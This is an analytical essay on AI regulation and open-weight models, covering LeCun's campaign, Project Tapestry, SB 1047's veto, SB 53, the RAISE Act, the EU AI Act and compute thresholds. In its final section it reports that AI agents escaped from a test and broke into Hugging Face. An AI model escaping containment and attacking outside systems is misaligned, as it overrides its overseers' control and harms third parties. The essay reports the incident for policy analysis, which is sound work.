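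The original developer also makes choices that are difficult to reverse. A model trained mostly on English usually breaks text in other scripts into more tokens, so the same sentence takes more computation to process. It also contains less information about places that its training data rarely mentions. Fine-tuning can change a model's responses about Taiwan with fairly little computation, as somebody did with Qwen 2, but adding a literature that was missing from the training data takes much more.

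The AI Alliance, an ally of LeCun's, wrote in its April 2026 announcement of a new project that open-weight models had widened access, but conceded that "core decisions" about data, objectives and design usually stayed with the institutions that made the models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that openness also needs investment and skills when he opened the June event at which LeCun spoke. He proposed a global AI fund, according to Richardson.

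Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with LeCun that poorer countries need open AI if they are to be more than customers. Alberto Gago, who enforces AI rules as head of Spain's AI supervision agency, said that digital sovereignty should belong to societies and not to "a few techno bros". At least one official who wants open AI therefore sees no conflict between openness and regulation.

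### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry tries to remove this dependence by having countries train the base model together. The alliance launched it on 7 April 2026, according to HPCwire's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry, Names Yann LeCun Chief Science Advisor* (2026). It is the only international result that clearly shows LeCun's influence. The project closely follows his earlier proposal to the Security Council, and he says he started it with colleagues at the alliance.

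Tapestry relies on a method known as federated training. Every partner starts with the same weights and trains them for a while on its own data and computers. It then sends back only the changes to the weights. The partners combine these changes, everyone takes the new version, and the process repeats. In the standard form of the method, each partner's change counts in proportion to its share of the data:

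new weights = old weights + the sum of (each partner's share × its change)

In an extreme case, one partner might have 99% of the data and another 1%. Suppose that training on the large partner's data alone would change a particular weight by −0.1, and training on the small partner's would change it by +1. The combined change is 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.089, so the weight moves in the wrong direction for the small partner's language. A real model has billions of weights, and the changes often won't conflict. The project could also give small languages more influence than their share of the data would, but someone has to decide how much. The alliance plans a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations", which may not include the countries with the least to contribute.

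LeCun wants partners to exchange weights as often as possible, but distance also makes this difficult. Sending the roughly 800 gigabytes of a model like Llama 3.1 405B takes about 11 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, while computers in a single data centre can combine their work every few seconds. Partners on different continents would have to compress their updates heavily or train separately for long periods, during which their copies of the model would diverge. Keeping the data local doesn't make it completely private either, because researchers have recovered passages of training text from finished models.

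The plan could still work, but it will be harder than LeCun's comparison with open-source software suggests. Volunteers could write Linux on cheap computers, whereas a competitive language model needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, and probably much more by 2026. In June LeCun reported a workshop in Paris, partners from countries including India, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and support from IBM and the main chip makers, but no trained model.

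Joint training would also make it harder to determine who is responsible for a model. SB 1047 placed its duties on whoever originally trained a covered model, who was easy to identify when a single company such as Meta did the training. If laboratories in a dozen countries trained one together, a court would have to decide which of them should have tested it, and most would be outside its jurisdiction. LeCun told the Security Council that foundation models must go through rigorous testing, but the alliance's launch announcement describes no safety tests and names nobody with the power to stop a release.

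## The veto and what later laws and releases show

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe how it would have affected open-weight models. The closest evidence comes from Newsom's reasons for vetoing it, the milder laws that followed, and developers' decisions since then about releasing their weights.

### Newsom's reasons and LeCun's

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention open source, start-ups or liability, the main subjects of LeCun's and Andrew Ng's campaign. He came closest to their arguments when he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. These objections are consistent with Ng's view that laws should regulate how models are used.

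In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if companies develop a system unsafely, nobody can enforce later restrictions on its users, "let alone on the systems themselves". This is about right for models whose weights have been downloaded to other people's computers, but too sweeping for closed models, because their developers can close users' accounts.

Newsom's other main objection was that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a reason to regulate more models, whereas LeCun thought current models were too weak to justify regulating any. Newsom also disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California might well have to act without Congress.

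Wiener complained that the veto message faulted his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The two objections are compatible if Newsom wanted the law to cover models based on danger instead of size, exempting large harmless models and including small dangerous ones. But someone would then have to determine which models are dangerous, and SB 1047's required tests were one way to do that.

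### What is known about who influenced him

Newsom had heard the open-source argument, though he left it out of his veto message. On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, he told an audience at Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco, that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". LeCun had been making that argument all summer, but so had Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla.

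Eight of California's representatives in Congress had also intervened. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, describes their intervention in a state bill as unusual. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, had already written to Wiener that his bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. In his message, Newsom praised other bills for dealing with misinformation, deepfakes, privacy and disruption at work, and said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. The message resembles Lofgren's letter at least as closely as it resembles anything LeCun posted.

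Wiener wrote that he would have welcomed these criticisms from the governor's office while there was still time to amend the bill. If the office had not shared them by then, Newsom may have decided late, or he may have decided early and looked for reasons afterwards. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" but did not name anyone who had changed Newsom's mind.

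Newsom's choice of advisers is more informative. After the veto he asked Li, whose article against the bill LeCun had endorsed, to help lead a working group on new rules, so he evidently trusted at least one prominent opponent of SB 1047. LeCun was not one of the group's leaders, so we can infer little about him from this.

### SB 53, California's replacement

Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

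SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, although Newsom had criticised the earlier bill for regulating by size. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and must tell the state about the worst safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

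SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that were hardest for open-weight developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a July draft under which giving outsiders a model to use, modify or copy was a form of deployment, so a company that posted weights had to publish a report on them. But the draft required companies to describe how they protected their "unreleased" weights, which implies that they could release others. Developers also had to describe how they would monitor incidents, but only for models they controlled. The committee noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, would not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

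A start-up that adapts someone else's open model has even less to worry about, because the law's definition of a developer covers only those who have themselves used 10^26 operations of computing. Without that limit, the law could have covered anyone who fine-tuned a very large open model, since the 10^26 operations include fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

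The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to publish required information, lies about its risks or breaks its own plan. The penalty for breaking a plan could indirectly affect open weights, because a company that promises to test how outsiders might fine-tune its model has to do so. A company can limit this obligation by promising less.

Wiener conceded a lot to get the law passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee had added outside audits from 2030, but the final law has none. The California State Assembly listed other late changes that September. They exempted risks from information already available to the public, reduced the duties of developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and limited some kinds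 of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. So Meta could accept a state law on model developers as long as it mainly required disclosure. LeCun's principle, however, would rule out both bills.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill closer to SB 1047, the RAISE Act. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

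The text treated harm done by other people more carefully than SB 1047 did. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a criminal used the model, the developer's conduct also had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be something reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced. This would have answered much of Ng's complaint that the builder of a model might be held liable for anything a stranger did with it, although cautious lawyers could still have argued about what was probable.

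The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models passed the legislature but never took effect, like the similar ban in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble the law California enacted after the veto, and the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban. Illinois has since enacted a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

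### The European duties and Meta's refusal

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and are the strictest in force. Even developers of open-weight models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold, its developer must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Wiener's office notes that European developers disclose their safety plans privately to a regulator, whereas SB 53 makes them public.

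A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. This is the closest thing now in force to SB 1047's duties about other people's copies of a model. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3×10^25 operations, far more than an ordinary start-up uses for fine-tuning.

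Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the law and would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe. He did not announce an end to open releases. Meta still had to comply with the law, but it could do so by other means.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed. Mistral's signature matters most here because the French company releases open weights and had fought the rules while legislators were writing them. In December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence. But that model uses about 41 billion of its weights for each token, so by the usual formula Mistral would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The model may well fall below that threshold, in which case its release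 shows little about how an open-weight developer copes with the heavier duties.

The laws compare with SB 1047 like this:

| Law | What it asks of the developer of a very large open-weight model | Duties about other people's modified copies | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, tests, audits, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Fines and uncapped damages, if a breach caused harm |
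| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plan, report on each model, incident reports | None | No new liability for harm; fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Safety plan, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | Indirectly, if misuse was probable | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | None | No new liability for harm; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
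| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Copyright policy and data summary; above 10^25 operations, also tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Partly, through the duty to reduce risks | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines in the European row are for breaking the Act's rules and do not compensate victims. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially, so the exemption might not cover a company that gives away weights to strengthen its business.

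LeCun seems to have said nothing in public about SB 53, the RAISE Act or Meta's refusal to sign the code, and he did not campaign against either state law as he had against SB 1047. But he had not changed his mind about regulation. In November 2025 Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent AI rules after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude. LeCun told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He said they were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". SB 53, which California had signed six weeks earlier, contained nothing that could have had that effect.

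LeCun then based his own company, AMI Labs, in Paris, under European law, the only law in this group that regulates model development with large fines. He had many other reasons to choose Paris, and the strictest rules may not cover the company's world models. Still, he evidently did not expect European law to make AI research impossible.

### Which companies opened or closed their models

If laws on model development were driving companies away from open weights, some of those companies would presumably mention it, since blaming a regulator is easier than admitting to a change of business plan. Few have:

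| Company | What it did | Reason it gave | Was regulation a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Withheld multimodal Llama models from the EU from 2024 | Unpredictable European rules | Yes |
| Tencent | Excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several open models | None in the licences | Probably |
| OpenAI | Released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 | Sam Altman had said it was "on the wrong side of history" | No |
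| Alibaba | Kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025 while releasing smaller ones | None that mentioned regulation | No sign of it |
| Meta | Kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, then released small open models in August | Care about what to open; later, American competitiveness | Not for closing Muse Spark |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Filtered training data and delayed a release, respectively, in 2026 | The models' hacking ability | No |

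The European rules that Meta objected to in 2024 were reportedly about privacy. Tencent's licences may be another case of legal risk keeping an open model out of a market. A licence would discourage a large German company from building on the weights, though it doesn't stop a programmer in Berlin from downloading them.

Competition explains more of these decisions than law does. Altman made his remark in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that China uses state policy and capital to promote open-weight models so that other countries will depend on them. They also concluded that developers have begun to make money from that dependence. If they are right about China's motives, Chinese companies could stop releasing the weights of their best models once they have enough customers, whatever Western law requires.

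Companies have kept releasing open weights under SB 53 and the European rules so far. This counts against a broad version of LeCun's position, that any regulation of model development drives out open models, but it does not refute his prediction about SB 1047. A company willing to publish a safety plan might still refuse to release weights if a court could later make it pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a stranger's attack. None of the table's laws now in force carries that risk. The European regulator also could not fine model developers before August 2026. In addition, many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which may worry less about American courts than Meta does.

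If SB 1047 had been law in April 2026, its opponents would probably have wrongly blamed it for Muse Spark's closed weights.

### The 10^26 threshold in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the totals include the later stages of training.

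The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic expected its future models to be much bigger. They became far more capable, but most stayed below 10^26 operations.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that the strongest Claude models had used more than 10^26 operations, which would be consistent with Kaplan's use of "most". SB 1047 might therefore have covered only Anthropic's strongest models.

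The bill's $100 million minimum would have widened the gap. At Lee's price, 10^26 operations cost about that much in 2024. If the price then fell, say, 30% a year, the same computing would cost $49 million two years later, and a developer would need about 2×10^26 operations to reach the minimum.

For LeCun's warning, the most telling cases are the open models themselves. Meta's largest announced Llama was Llama 4 Behemoth, which it described in April 2025 and never released. The model used 288 billion weights for each token, and Meta trained the Llama 4 family on about 30 trillion tokens:

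6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2×10^25 operations

That is about half the threshold. SB 1047 would not have covered Behemoth, or any Llama model whose size and training data Meta made public.

The threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have excluded GLM-5.3 too, the Z.ai model that produced working attacks on Firefox. Even if the model used all 320 billion of its weights for every token, Z.ai would have had to train it on 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it used a tenth of them, which is common in models of this kind, it would have needed 520 trillion tokens. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but that stage would have had to be enormous to make up the difference.

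LeCun was wrong to think that the final bill would have killed open-source AI, at least in its first two years, because developers could get close to the frontier without training a covered model. But almost nobody expected this in 2024, when both opponents and supporters assumed that the best models would keep needing more computing power.

The same calculation is embarrassing for the bill's supporters, who wanted a law against AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 1047 would probably not have covered the most worrying open model of 2026. Supporters could reply that it would still have applied to the largest models, where new dangers tend to appear first, and that the legislature could have amended it.

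They also gave up a better definition, the May 2024 test that covered models based on their performance as well as the computing used to train them. If, hypothetically, developers learned to get the same ability from a third of the computing each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only 1.1×10^25 in 2026. The May definition would still have covered that model and practically every leading open model of 2026, which would have made LeCun's warning much easier to defend. When Wiener dropped the test in June, he removed most of the threat to open weights and also most of the bill's ability to keep up with the technology.

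Newsom was right that the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger, though the models that proved him right are general-purpose, not the specialised kind he described. Yet he then signed SB 53 with the same threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) at least acknowledges the problem in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that lawmakers may then need to pass another law.

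Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy, strengthens LeCun's objection. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 operations as a burden on smaller developers (EconoTimes, in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He said the leading models used roughly 10^27, about 100 times the cutoff. Kaplan's statement a few days later implies that most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the cutoff. But Sacks was right that the cutoff would reach smaller developers, because at Lee's price 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can afford. Such a law would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek's V3.

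Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed measuring ability more directly. He suggested that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient method lowers the loss, so a company couldn't stay under such a limit just by using less computing. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become much better at hacking without its pretraining loss changing. Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous models and leave harmless ones alone will probably have to rely on tests of what a model can do, as SB 1047 did once a model was large enough.

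### Newsom's return to the subject

The first serious case under SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. This was probably because the final law required death or bodily injury, whereas the July 2025 draft had counted a loss of control that damaged property. SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, if the model was large enough. Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

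That September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

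Several of these proposals go further than SB 1047, which let developers write their own safety plans and left emergency orders to the courts. They also regulate model development, so Newsom's position is now very different from the part of his veto message that LeCun could have agreed with.

The shutdown power revives the spring 2024 argument over copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. If the eventual law requires developers to be able to shut down every copy, nobody could legally release the weights of a model it covers. Wiener did not clearly limit that duty to copies under the developer's control until August 2024. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to adopt the same limit.
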